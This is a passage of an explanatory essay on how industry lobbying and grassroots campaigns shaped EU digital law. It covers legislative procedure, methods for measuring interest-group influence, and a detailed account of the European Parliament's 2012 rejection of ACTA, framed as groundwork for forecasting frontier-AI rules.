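# How industry coalitions and grassroots campaigns shaped EU digital law, and what that predicts for frontier-AI rules

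## How is an EU digital law made, and where can outsiders influence it?

The European Union (EU) sets common rules for its 27 member states on personal data, online copyright, digital markets and, since 2024, artificial intelligence. Companies and citizens both try to shape these rules while they are still drafts. Many companies lobby through industry coalitions, in which firms and trade associations promote a shared position. Citizens more often take part through grassroots campaigns, in which small organised groups get large numbers of people to protest, sign petitions, and call or write to legislators.

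Three cases show how differently such efforts can end. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights that the EU negotiated with ten other countries. The European Parliament rejected it in July 2012, after protests across Europe, and it never came into force. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2012, and negotiators agreed on the final text in December 2015 after very heavy industry lobbying. The copyright directive makes large platforms such as YouTube legally responsible for copyrighted material that users upload, and gives press publishers rights over the online use of their articles. The Commission proposed it in 2016, and it became law in 2019 despite mass protests.

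Three cases are too few to prove a rule about who wins, but they can support rough forecasts of how new fights with similar features will turn out. One feature that varied between the cases was the legal form of the text, which affected what outsiders could hope to get.

### What kind of rule is at stake

A regulation, such as the GDPR, binds everyone in full and applies directly in every member state. A directive, such as the one on copyright, binds each member state to a result but leaves the form and methods to national authorities. Both definitions come from Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012). A directive gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law, because each national parliament has to write it into national law. A firm or campaign that lost in Brussels can try again in 27 capitals.

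Changing one sentence of an international agreement such as ACTA means going back to every government that negotiated it, so the text is effectively fixed by the time most people hear of it.

A voluntary code doesn't bind anyone who stays out of it, but it can matter a great deal if regulators treat it as the accepted way to comply with a binding law. The 2025 Code of Practice, which shows makers of general-purpose AI models how to comply with the EU's AI Act, is such a code. Parliament does not vote on a code's wording, so outsiders who want to change the wording need to persuade the people who draft it.

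### From proposal to law

Normally only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament, the national governments and citizens can ask it for a proposal, but the Commission decides whether to act and must give its reasons, as the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains. Before the Commission proposes anything significant, its own rules call for a public consultation and an impact assessment, which is a study of the options and their likely economic, social and environmental effects.

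Anyone can answer a public consultation, but the answers are not necessarily representative. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) reports that the consultation on these rules drew 288 submissions, including 122 from business associations and companies, 65 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and 29 from individual EU citizens. The subject is dry, and a more heated one would presumably draw more citizens.

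Commission officials want expert information from outsiders because they lack the staff and money to gather it themselves. In *Lobbying and Lawmaking in the European Union*, a study of how EU copyright law developed, Farrand describes lobbying as an exchange in which institutions give influence in return for information. Firms are well placed to supply that information because they know better than any official how a rule would affect their business. The best time to lobby is before a draft exists, because defending wording already in the proposal is usually easier than getting someone else's wording changed.

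The Commission can also skip the public consultation if it considers a proposal urgent. It did so in 2025 with Omnibus I, a proposal to cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their suppliers. It held a closed roundtable of 110 organisations instead. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found that at least two-thirds of them represented business and 13 called themselves NGOs. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission prepared this and two other sets of "urgent" proposals. The Commission has since listed the circumstances it will count as urgent. One is a "political context creating a need for urgent action" (European Ombudsman, *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better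 Regulation' rules*, 2026), which could cover almost anything. Omnibus I was not about digital policy, but the Commission has the same discretion over digital proposals.

Once the Commission has published a proposal, Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, examine it in parallel. In Parliament, one committee takes the lead, and one political group names the rapporteur, the member of the European Parliament (MEP) who drafts Parliament's position and negotiates for it. The other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who coordinate their groups' amendments and represent them in the later negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. Lobbyists can therefore focus on a handful of the 720 MEPs and their assistants. These people want to know what voters think, and they want arguments and draft amendments they can use immediately.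 In an interview that Farrand quotes, a parliamentary adviser said of interest groups that "it is very tempting to copy and paste their amendments and voting lists".

The committee's report usually becomes Parliament's mandate for negotiation without a vote of all MEPs. The committee announces its decision in plenary, the sitting of the full Parliament. Opponents then have until the end of the next day to demand a vote, which generally requires the support of a tenth of MEPs. These challenges rarely succeed. Of the 187 committee mandates at first reading between 2019 and 2024, MEPs challenged 20 and overturned none, according to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service. In 2018, however, MEPs overturned the mandate on the copyright directive, which opened the text to amendments from the full Parliament.

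In the Council, a working party of national experts examines the technical points, and the member states' ambassadors handle the politically sensitive ones. The governments often agree on a "general approach", which gives Parliament an idea of their political position. To adopt a law they need a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* adds that an abstention counts as a vote against, and that four governments can block a text if they represent more than 35% of the population. Both rules help anyone who wants to stop or weaken a text. Germany, France and Italy together have close to half of the EU's population, so they could block a text with any fourth government.

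The Council is the hardest of the three institutions for outsiders to reach in Brussels. Crespy and Parks (2017), in *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU*, a study centred on the campaign against ACTA, describe it as mostly closed to outside groups at EU level. Outsiders instead lobby in the national capitals, where ministers want to know how the text would affect their own country's firms, budget and voters.

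When Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation on the final text. They work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise as it develops. By Del Monte's figures, there were 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024. Of the 415 laws in that period, 118 needed no trilogue, and the rest averaged a little over three each. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the governments. The Commission is officially there to help the two sides agree, though one expert whom Del Monte cites argues that it often defends its own draft. At this stage, all of them want outsiders to quickly suggest wording that both sides can accept.

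To offer such wording, a lobbyist has to know what is in the fourth column, which the institutions rarely publish during the talks. Four civil society organisations asked for the latest version of the table on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, and had to take the matter to the Ombudsman, who stressed in 2023 that access is useful only if it comes in time. People with a friendly contact in the negotiations can object to a sentence while it can still be changed, but most others see it only after the deal is done, unless it leaks.

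Parliament and the Council must then formally approve the deal. MEPs may still table amendments, but any that passed would send the text back for renegotiation, so the final vote is close to a yes-or-no choice. Of the laws adopted between 2019 and 2024, 86% passed at first reading, and none needed a third reading, the last the treaties allow.

Lobbying continues after a law is adopted. Governments have to put directives into national law, the Commission writes detailed rules under many regulations, and legislators can amend any law. Officials at this stage want evidence on the cost and feasibility of compliance, and the firms that have to comply hold most of it.

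### When Parliament can only accept or refuse

Treaties like ACTA go through the consent procedure. The Commission negotiates with the foreign governments, and Parliament votes on the finished text. Parliament can accept or reject the text but cannot amend it, and the Council cannot overturn its decision (EUR-Lex, *Special legislative procedure*). Parliament has some influence before the vote. The Commission must keep MEPs informed from an early stage, some MEPs may attend negotiations as observers, and Parliament can ask the EU's Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties (Mańko 2024, *The European Parliament's role in concluding international agreements*). Parliament can also delay its consent or threaten to refuse it (Bardou and Delreux, *In the end, it could be a 'no'*).

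A yes-or-no vote helps a grassroots campaign because there is one question and one date, so thousands of people can send their MEPs the same short message. MEPs who object for unrelated reasons can vote together without having to agree on an alternative. For example, Crespy and Parks report that opponents of ACTA warned both that it would hinder trade in generic medicines and that it would make criminals of people who share files. The agreement's supporters had very little to bargain with, because they could not drop the most disputed article to win back a wavering MEP. But a campaign that falls a few votes short gets nothing. Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

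Campaigners have to do more when legislators can amend a text. Opposing it is seldom enough, because someone has to propose what Article 6 or Article 17 should contain instead and keep making the case to the right people for two or three years. That suits organisations with lawyers in Brussels. Amendments also make partial victories possible for both industry and campaigners, and they let a rapporteur answer a protest with an exemption that satisfies some of the protesters and weakens the case of the rest.

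### Inside lobbying, outside lobbying, salience and access

Farrand counts any attempt to influence public policy as lobbying, whether by a trade association or a citizen with a petition. Inside lobbying is direct contact with officials and legislators through meetings, position papers and draft amendments. Outside lobbying works through public opinion, using media work, protests and mass messages to legislators. Companies use outside lobbying too, for example by buying advertisements, and digital-rights groups also meet MEPs. Crespy and Parks, who call the two strategies "conventional" and "unconventional", argue that campaigns do best when they combine them. In their account, meetings win over the first sympathetic MEPs, and protest then gives others, concerned about re-election, a reason to join them. Their argument rests on one successful campaign and comparisons with only a few others,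 so it is better evidence of how outside pressure can work than of how often it does.

Farrand's main claim is that industry can largely set the terms of a law when its salience (the public and media attention it gets) is low, but loses much of that power when salience is high. He based this on three copyright directives that passed and on ACTA, which failed. The 2019 copyright directive, which came after his study, is harder to explain this way because it passed despite public attention.

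Access means that an institution hears you. It can lead to influence, but the two are easy to confuse, particularly when the only public record is a list of meetings. Kergueno and colleagues report that ExxonMobil met the commissioner in charge of simplification the day before the Omnibus I roundtable, and later said that its advocacy had changed one of the two laws at issue. The meeting shows that the company had access, but its statement is weaker evidence of influence, since lobbyists have reason to take credit for results they like and other companies had asked for similar changes.

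The AI Act's rules for the most capable AI models raise the same questions. The same institutions wrote them through the ordinary legislative procedure, left much of the detail to a voluntary code, and reopened the law within two years. At each stage, firms and campaigners had to work out whom to approach and what to offer them.

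## What counts as winning, and how can influence be measured?

Lobbyists can get what they asked for without having caused it. A trade association may ask for a softer rule that most governments already wanted, and a campaign may demand the rejection of a bill that was going to fail anyway. Political scientists therefore separate success, meaning the law came out close to what a group wanted, from influence, meaning the group's actions helped bring that about, which is much harder to measure.

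### Three ways to look for influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares the three methods researchers have mostly used. One is process tracing, which means following the steps from lobbying to decision. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, whom it met, how those people responded and whether its ideas turned up in the law. For example, Maria Green Cowles argued in 1995 that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, helped to get the Single European Act passed in the 1980s. Her evidence was that the group had access to key decision-makers, that its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and that the timing fitted.

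A researcher who knows one case this well can rule out many rival explanations. But lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence, which researchers can easily mistake for a lack of influence. Interviews fill some of the gaps, though lobbyists tend to claim credit and officials tend to deny that anyone swayed them. Researchers also lack a common standard for what counts as a lot of influence. An oil companies' forum avoided an EU compensation fund for oil pollution that it had strongly opposed, yet the scholar who studied the case judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür suggests that a group that achieved its aims should be judged more influential.

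A simpler method is to ask participants or expert observers who was influential. Their answers can cover every channel of influence, including those that leave no documents, but they reflect reputation rather than actual influence. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. On EU trade policy, NGOs and business lobbyists complained about each other's power.

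The remaining method is preference attainment, which compares the final law with what each group asked for. Researchers can apply it to hundreds of issues, and it can pick up the effects of secret lobbying because it doesn't require anyone to have observed the lobbying. *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* (Vannoni, 2016) describes it as the field's dominant method. But a group may publicly ask for more than it expects to get, and a firm that loses on four points out of five may have won the only one it cared about. Dür expects process tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it, so he recommends combining methods where possible.

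### Scoring a law from 0 to 100

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, calculated preference attainment with a short formula:

success = |ideal − fallback| − |ideal − outcome|

The vertical bars mean distance, so the sign of the difference inside them doesn't matter. The ideal is the rule the group wants, and the outcome is the rule it gets. The fallback, which researchers call the reversion point, is the rule that would apply if no new law passed. A group scores above zero if the outcome is closer to its ideal than the fallback is.

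Suppose the EU is deciding how carefully online marketplaces must check their sellers, where 0 means no checks and 100 means the strictest checks anyone has proposed. An industry coalition wants 20, a campaign group wants 90, and the final law lands at 50. Industry is 30 points from its ideal and the campaign group is 40 points from its own, so on distance alone industry did better. The fallback can reverse that result:

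| What applies if no new law passes | Industry coalition (wants 20) | Campaign group (wants 90) |
|---|---|---|
| No checks (0) | 20 − 30 = −10 | 90 − 40 = +50 |
| An older, stricter law (70) | 50 − 30 = +20 | 20 − 40 = −20 |

The new law is the same in both rows, but the campaign group won in the first because the alternative was no checks, while industry won in the second because the new law relaxed an older law.

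The same thing happens if someone measures from the Commission's proposal instead of the fallback. If the proposal stood at 70 and there was no older law, industry could truthfully say both that it had cut the proposal by 20 points and that it would have been better off with no law. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) found, using simulations and real data, that including a fallback changes who looks successful, but how it is included makes little difference.

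A dispute over tyre noise shows how the formula works in practice. Tyre and car makers wanted no tighter limits, which was also the fallback, so their position and the fallback both stood at 0. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger car tyres, which stood at 100. The law set limits of 70 to 74 decibels depending on tyre width, which a Commission official placed at 75. The manufacturers therefore scored −75 and the environmental groups +75.

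What happens if a proposal fails matters for AI too. Before the AI Act, a failed proposal would have left the EU without a dedicated AI law. Now, if a proposal to amend the Act fails, the Act still applies, so companies that dislike its rules have something to gain from new legislation.

### Where the scores mislead

A group can score high by luck. If the institutions would have settled on 50 without hearing from anyone, the campaign group in the first row of the table would still score +50. Dür and colleagues accept this, but argue that luck alone wouldn't produce a consistent link between the type of group and its success. However, if the Commission and Parliament favour consumer protection for reasons of their own, consumer groups will consistently get what they want whether or not their lobbying has any effect.

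A coalition can also have influence and still score low. The industry coalition lost 10 points when the fallback was 0, but without its lobbying the law might have ended at 80, and the coalition would have lost 40.

Scores can miss influence exerted before the Commission published its proposal. Dür imagines a directive that passes with hardly any lobbying. Interest groups might seem to have had no effect, when they had already got their wishes into the draft. Stevens and Willems (2024), in *Information, politicization, and reputation*, quote the political scientist David Lowery's warning that early influence may amount to "largely rigging the game before it has even begun".

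The evidence is mixed on who benefits from this early stage. The political scientist Marcel Hanegraaff counted lobbyists' contacts with the Commission and found that companies were the first to raise new issues, according to ACES (2021), a research centre at the University of Amsterdam. This shows early access, but he had not yet finished analysing influence. Stevens and Willems studied 158 groups on 65 issues related to the European Green Deal, the EU's environmental programme. Groups that stressed how much support they had were better at getting issues onto the Commission's agenda, or keeping them off, than groups that stressed expertise. The difference disappeared on issues that attracted little attention.

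Stevens reports in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* that citizen groups had more influence over the agenda than business did, but only when they got media attention. He and Willems both used 37 interviews with Commission officials and 818 media articles, so their results probably overlap and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

Blocking a law is easier to observe than shaping one. When Parliament rejected ACTA, its opponents had clearly got what they wanted. When a word changes in a long regulation, a dozen people may have asked for it, and the public may never notice. This can make a campaign that defeats a law look more powerful than a lobbyist who quietly rewrites one. But blocking is hard to observe when lobbyists stop a law before the Commission proposes it, because there is no text or vote to study. Dür points out that researchers who pick their cases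 from published proposals will therefore underestimate influence.

### Who won across 70 proposals?

Dür and colleagues applied their formula to 70 Commission proposals made between 2008 and 2010. They sampled proposals at random and, with six exceptions, kept only those mentioned in at least two of five chosen newspapers. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and, for each, placed the interest groups, the EU institutions, the outcome and the fallback on a scale from 0 to 100. The data cover 1,043 advocates, 651 of them from business. The researchers checked 251 of the positions against the groups' submissions to public consultations, and the two sources agreed closely.

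Citizen groups, such as environmental and human rights organisations, did much better than business. Counting a gain of more than five points as a win and a loss of more than five as a defeat, 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost. For business the figures were 39% and 44%. The average scores also varied with the type of dispute:

| Average success score | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
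| All issues | −1.8 | +25.2 |
| Groups strongly disagreed | −8.7 | +28.1 |
| Groups mostly agreed | +9.6 | +15.8 |
| Parliament had equal power with the Council | −2.6 | +30.8 |
| Other procedures, where Parliament was mostly just consulted | +23.6 | +14.1 |

The researchers attribute this to the kind of law the Commission was proposing. The EU had already removed many of the trade barriers between its members, as business had wanted. To stay active and expand its role, the Commission turned to rules on consumer protection, the environment and working conditions. Citizen groups and Parliament tended to support these rules, while business preferred the status quo. Nearly all proposals eventually pass, so the side that wanted change usually gained something.

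One objection is that business often defended the status quo, and the formula gives defenders no way to win. The fallback was the ideal outcome for 36% of business actors, so their best possible score was zero. The findings stayed the same when Dür and colleagues removed every group in that position.

This does not fully answer the objection, because most business groups that remained still wanted less regulation than the Commission did. A company that expected a rule with a strictness of 80 and got 50 would still score badly if it had wanted 20 and the fallback was 0. In *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) describe business lobbying as an attempt to limit losses. They expected the GDPR to be weaker than the Commission's proposal but still unlikely to be a success for business. A reader who had worked in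 lobbying commented that companies ask for more than they expect to get, and that a minor concession can be worth millions of euros to a multinational. So the study is good evidence that business often disliked the laws it got, but much weaker evidence that its lobbying failed.

Media coverage had no clear link with success in this study. That does not necessarily contradict Farrand's claim that industry loses power when the public is paying attention, because the researchers tested whether coverage helped groups in general, not whether it hurt business. They had also left out most proposals that newspapers ignored.

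In a later paper, *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen used case studies of chemicals, finance and trade to answer three criticisms of their earlier finding. They rejected the suggestions that business wins before the proposal appears, or makes up for losses on one law with gains on another. They accepted that business does better in decisions that are not legislation, which could matter for the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice. In their 2019 book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, they conclude more cautiously that, overall, business is no more influential than other interests.

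The pattern may also have changed since 2010. If the side that wants change has the advantage, business should do better when the Commission proposes to cut rules. Stevens likewise thinks the current push for deregulation may give business the advantage again.

### Matching lobby papers with MEPs' words

In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) looked for lobbyists' ideas in 51,432 speeches and 88,853 amendments from the Parliament of 2014 to 2019. They collected 48,970 probable position papers from 2,558 trade associations, professional bodies, unions and NGOs. A language model summarised the papers and speeches, and turned each amendment into a sentence that a lobby supporting it might write. Software then compared the texts by meaning, so a match didn't require identical words.

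Software that compares texts can rate two on the same subject as similar even when they take opposite positions. In one case, it matched a speech praising the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, with a paper urging the Commission not to adopt it. The pair scored 0.904 for similarity out of a maximum of 1, almost as high as the 0.916 for two texts that both supported a new type of pension. The researchers therefore added a second model to filter out contradictions.

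No list of confirmed links between MEPs and lobbies exists, so Suresh and colleagues checked their results against retweets and published meetings. Given one MEP-lobby pair with such a link and one without, their best methods ranked the linked pair higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. At the cut-off they chose, they found about a third of the retweet links and wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs. Fewer than 1 in 100 possible pairs had retweeted each other, so most of the flagged pairs had no retweet link, although some may still have agreed.

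The researchers warn that a match shows similar views but does not prove influence. An MEP may have held the view for years, or the MEP and the group may both have taken it from someone else. Environmental and social groups matched mostly with left-leaning MEPs, and technology and pharmaceutical groups with right-leaning ones, as one would expect even without lobbying. The data also leave out papers from individual companies, many of which lobby MEPs directly.

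Identical wording is stronger evidence of influence. Dozens of amendments to the GDPR repeated corporate lobby papers word for word, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013). But the original author may be hard to identify, because groups borrow from each other. Pagliari and Young, in *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups*, use shared passages in consultation responses to trace these exchanges. Even if an MEP tables a copied amendment, it may never become law.

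Other researchers compare the Commission's proposal with the final law. Cross and Hermansson (2017), in *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union*, measured how many edits it would take to turn one into the other. The count shows how much legislators changed the proposal, but not who persuaded them. It also gives little weight to replacing "shall" with "should", which can turn a duty into a recommendation.

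### A yardstick for ACTA, the GDPR, copyright and AI

Scoring a law out of 100 requires people who can place every group on every disputed issue. With only a few laws, it is simpler to take what each side said it wanted before the result was known, and compare that with the rules at four points:

1. The Commission's proposal, which shows whose wishes were already in the text when the public debate began.
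2. Parliament's position, which shows what MEPs added, removed or refused to accept.
3. The final text, which shows what survived the negotiations with the Council.
4. The period after adoption, when delays, guidance, national laws, weak enforcement or new amendments can give a side back what it had lost.

ACTA needs a small adjustment, because Parliament's vote was also the final outcome and left no treaty to enforce.

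What would have applied if the text had failed also matters at each point. A side can win compared with the proposal but lose compared with having no law, and the account should include both results. A group can succeed in this sense without having caused the outcome, so crediting it with influence takes further evidence, such as a legislator who changed position after hearing from it or a draft that adopted its wording.

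## Why did Parliament reject ACTA after the Commission had negotiated it?

When the EU signed ACTA in January 2012, the Commission and most national governments supported it, and Parliament had already endorsed it once. Less than six months later, only 39 MEPs voted for it. In between, large numbers of people had protested, first in Poland and then across Europe. MEPs could respond quickly because a few of them had spent two years preparing the case against the treaty with digital-rights groups.

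### What ACTA would have required

ACTA set out how governments should act against counterfeit goods and online copyright infringement, without changing the length or scope of copyrights and trademarks. Some of its measures were compulsory and others optional. Like a directive, it needed further legislation to take effect, according to Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* (2012), a copy of Parliament's background note.

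The most disputed parts of ACTA concerned criminal penalties and the internet. Farrand compares the draft that the EU released in April 2010 with the final text. The draft called for criminal penalties for deliberate copyright piracy "on a commercial scale", but defined that phrase to include infringements with "no direct or indirect motivation of financial gain". Someone who shared music files for free might have counted as a criminal. The final text narrowed the definition to acts "carried out as commercial activities for direct or indirect economic or commercial advantage". It still applied the criminal rules online, and because the definition began with "at least", governments could adopt a broader one.

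Critics of ACTA's internet provisions feared that service providers would have to police their customers. Statewatch, a European civil liberties monitoring group, argued that the treaty would give private companies too much power over what people did online and let them bypass the courts. The Commission repeatedly assured Parliament that ACTA would not introduce "three strikes" rules, under which people lose their internet connection after repeated infringements. But Crespy and Parks report that when the Commission sent Parliament a second draft, inconsistencies made some MEPs suspect that negotiators had removed the passages most likely to cause trouble.

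### Who saw the drafts

The United States and Japan began informal talks on ACTA in 2006. Formal negotiations started in June 2008 and also included the EU, Australia, Canada, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. They took place outside the World Trade Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization, the usual forums. Academic critics cited by Farrand saw this as a way to keep out countries such as China and India, which might have objected.

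Each party had to keep the talks confidential, so legislatures knew little about the details. But IBM, Time Warner and the International Intellectual Property Alliance, which represents American copyright industries, could see negotiating documents as "cleared advisors". Farrand infers that they had considerable power over the agenda. Their access is well established, but it doesn't show which clauses they wrote or changed.

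The public learned of the talks in May 2008, when WikiLeaks published a paper on the parties' opening positions. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, leaked drafts in 2009 and 2010. The negotiators narrowed the criminal clause after these leaks, perhaps because of the publicity, although governments may also have had their own objections to it.

### Parliament's narrow endorsement in 2010

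The secrecy around ACTA annoyed MEPs of all parties. In 2010, a large majority of them signed a demand for full access to the documents. The demand came from an alliance between the Greens/EFA group and campaigners such as La Quadrature du Net and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations. The alliance avoided arguing about the treaty's content at this stage, which helped it win support from the right as well as the left.

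MEPs split when they had to judge the treaty itself. On 24 November 2010 they rejected a resolution from the Socialists, Liberals, Greens and Left, and adopted a less critical one from the conservative groups by 331 votes to 294. The adopted resolution welcomed stronger international enforcement and accepted the Commission's view that ACTA would not change EU law. Horten (2010), in *European Parliament fails citizens over ACTA*, took the result as proof that industry had captured the conservative groups.

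ACTA's majority was always thin, since the resolution would have failed if 19 MEPs had switched sides. Yet in the Pirate Party's *How We Won ACTA*, the Swedish MEP Christian Engström estimates that only about 15% of Parliament opposed the treaty in January 2012. Both figures may be roughly right, because many Socialists and Liberals who criticised ACTA had not decided to vote against it. But Engström helped run the campaign, and a low estimate makes its success look more impressive.

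Industry, meanwhile, kept to inside lobbying. *EU Parliament's Kangaroo Group hops onto ACTA* (Horten, 2011) describes plans for a lunch for MEPs in October 2011 called "Facts about ACTA", where the speakers were to include one of the Commission's negotiators and Marielle Gallo, a French conservative MEP who supported the treaty. On 16 December, EU fisheries ministers approved signing the treaty, according to the Greens/EFA's *ACTA Diary* (2012). EU ministers often approve agreed texts at meetings on other subjects, but the use of a fisheries meeting suggests that the governments expected little controversy. La Quadrature du Net released a widely viewed video against the treaty late that year, but Crespy and Parks found that the campaigners were becoming disheartened and thinking of going to court instead.

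### Three weeks in January and February 2012

On 18 January 2012, thousands of websites, including Wikipedia and Reddit, blacked out their pages to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a US bill that would have made internet providers block sites accused of piracy. Its sponsor postponed the bill two days later. The blackout also affected Europeans, and Farrand argues that many of them learned of ACTA through it.

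Around the same time, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, announced that his country would sign ACTA, and called the treaty a success of Poland's recent Council presidency. A Facebook page against ACTA drew 100,000 views in less than 48 hours. Protests began on 20 January, and within days they drew 15,000 people in Kraków and 5,000 in Wrocław. Open Society Foundations' *ACTA, European Realpolitik, and Polish Society* describes the movement as non-partisan and dominated by young people. The issue was probably more sensitive in Poland because the communist government had used copyright for censorship in its last years.

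The EU and 22 member states signed the treaty in Tokyo on 26 January. The same day, the press reported that Parliament's rapporteur, the French Socialist Kader Arif, had resigned in protest. He accused the right of rushing the treaty through before the public noticed. The Polish protests were then six days old and the wider European ones had hardly started, so his complaints about the procedure probably mattered more than the protests did. Crespy and Parks treat his resignation as an effect of the protests, but they wrongly place it weeks after the protests began.

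Tusk gave way in February, saying that the treaty didn't reflect "the realities of the twenty-first century" and that Poland would not ratify it. Germany, Latvia, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia also delayed signing or ratifying it. Slovenia's ambassador to Japan publicly apologised for signing it. During a day of action on 11 February, more than 25,000 people protested in Germany and thousands more in Bulgaria, France, Romania, the UK and elsewhere.

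The US blackout, Tusk's announcement and the signing ceremony fell within nine days of each other, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The blackout gave Europeans a recent example of online protest stopping a law. It alone can't explain why the largest early protests were in Poland, where the prime minister had just promised to sign. The blackout also makes it harder to describe ACTA's defeat as citizens beating business, because some of the world's largest websites had helped to make online copyright enforcement a public issue.

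### How Parliament got to a vote

On 22 February, the Commission said it would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether ACTA was compatible with fundamental rights. The Greens, who had long called for this, welcomed it. But a ruling would take time, and one in ACTA's favour would weaken its opponents' main argument.

Parliament didn't have to wait for the Court to answer the Commission's request, but it would have had to delay its vote if it had requested an opinion itself. On 27 March, the International Trade Committee decided not to request one. This kept the final vote close in time to the protests, and the Greens soon called any proposal to wait for the Court a delaying tactic.

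Arif's successor as rapporteur, the British Labour MEP David Martin, recommended rejection in April because the text left the meaning of "commercial scale" and the role of internet providers unclear, might criminalise individuals and could interrupt supplies of generic medicines. Not all of his Socialist colleagues were convinced. Some came from countries whose governments had signed, and several southern Europeans wanted tougher action against counterfeit clothing. Martin and Bernd Lange, who led the group's work on trade, organised a series of debates to win them over. The Socialist and Liberal groups both came out against the treaty that month.

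The votes then went against ACTA one after another:

| 2012 | Who voted | To reject ACTA | Against rejecting it | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | Industry Committee | 31 | 25 | not given |
| 31 May | Legal Affairs Committee | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 31 May | Civil Liberties Committee | 36 | 1 | 21 |
| 21 June | International Trade Committee | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 July | Full Parliament | 478 | 39 | 165 |

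On 4 June the Development Committee also recommended rejection. In the Legal Affairs Committee, Gallo had drafted an opinion in favour of the treaty, but her colleagues turned it into a recommendation to reject, and she said she would take her name off it.

In the trade committee, the conservative groups tried to postpone the vote and lost by 12 to 19. They tried again on 4 July, when Christofer Fjellner, the conservatives' lead MEP on the file, moved to send ACTA back to committee until the Court had ruled (Horten, 2012, *Wow what a scorcher! ACTA slaughtered 478 to 39*). A large majority refused. The European Parliament's press release (2012) linked the 165 abstentions to this refusal. Engström thought most of the abstainers were supporters who knew they would lose. Even if all of them had voted for the treaty, it would have lost by 478 to 204.

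The Parliament that rejected ACTA had largely the same members as the one that endorsed it in 2010, because there was no European election in between. The rejection therefore has to be mostly the result of MEPs changing their minds, or at least how they were prepared to vote in public.

### How protest became votes

Dür and Mateo, in *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, drew on 80 interviews with groups on both sides, in five countries and at European and international level. They conclude that citizen groups won by arousing the public and so forcing business into outside lobbying, for which it was "ill-prepared". Dür and Mateo (2014) describe a chain reaction in which a few groups drew attention to the issue, the attention drew in more groups, and decision-makers then backed away from ratification. Interviewing both sides makes it harder for either to exaggerate. But the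 interviews took place in late 2012 and early 2013, when everyone knew the result, and people explaining a defeat may make it sound more predictable than it was.

Crespy and Parks, who also used interviews and online research, stress what happened inside Parliament. After the 2009 election, the Greens/EFA group took in MEPs from the Swedish Pirate Party and hired one of its activists as an adviser on internet policy. The group then shared work on ACTA with outside campaigners. The Polish protesters had no connection with this alliance, but it used the attention they had created. EDRi, which MEPs regarded as expert and less political, approached receptive conservatives, while grassroots groups concentrated on undecided Socialists and Liberals. La Quadrature du Net and the Pirate Party also helped the protests spread west, and on 9 June people demonstrated in 120 cities.

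This account explains, as salience alone does not, why the Socialists had ready-made legal arguments, and colleagues who could explain them, when they wanted to oppose the treaty. Engström makes the same point, comparing the campaign to squeezing a toothpaste tube from both sides. *The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement and European Civil Society* (Losey, 2014) likewise finds that a small core of the organisations involved worked more as connecting points in a network than as leaders.

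Farrand tested the salience explanation by counting stories about ACTA on BBC News and in the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph*. He found 25 from the first announcement of the talks to December 2011, and 39 between January and July 2012. Since the earlier period covered about three years, the monthly rate rose roughly ninefold. The timing fits his argument well, but all three outlets are British, and the protests were strongest in Poland and Germany. The count can't show whether coverage changed MEPs' minds or journalists were following a shift among MEPs that had already begun.

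The emphasis of the coverage also mattered. A German working paper, *Politische Diskursnetzwerke und der Konflikt um das Anti-Piraterie-Abkommen ACTA* (2013), used software to map which participants used which arguments over time. Two camps formed, and ACTA's opponents came to dominate the debate by establishing their framing of the issue. Protesters talked about freedom and democracy, which most people care about more than trademark enforcement.

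### Other explanations

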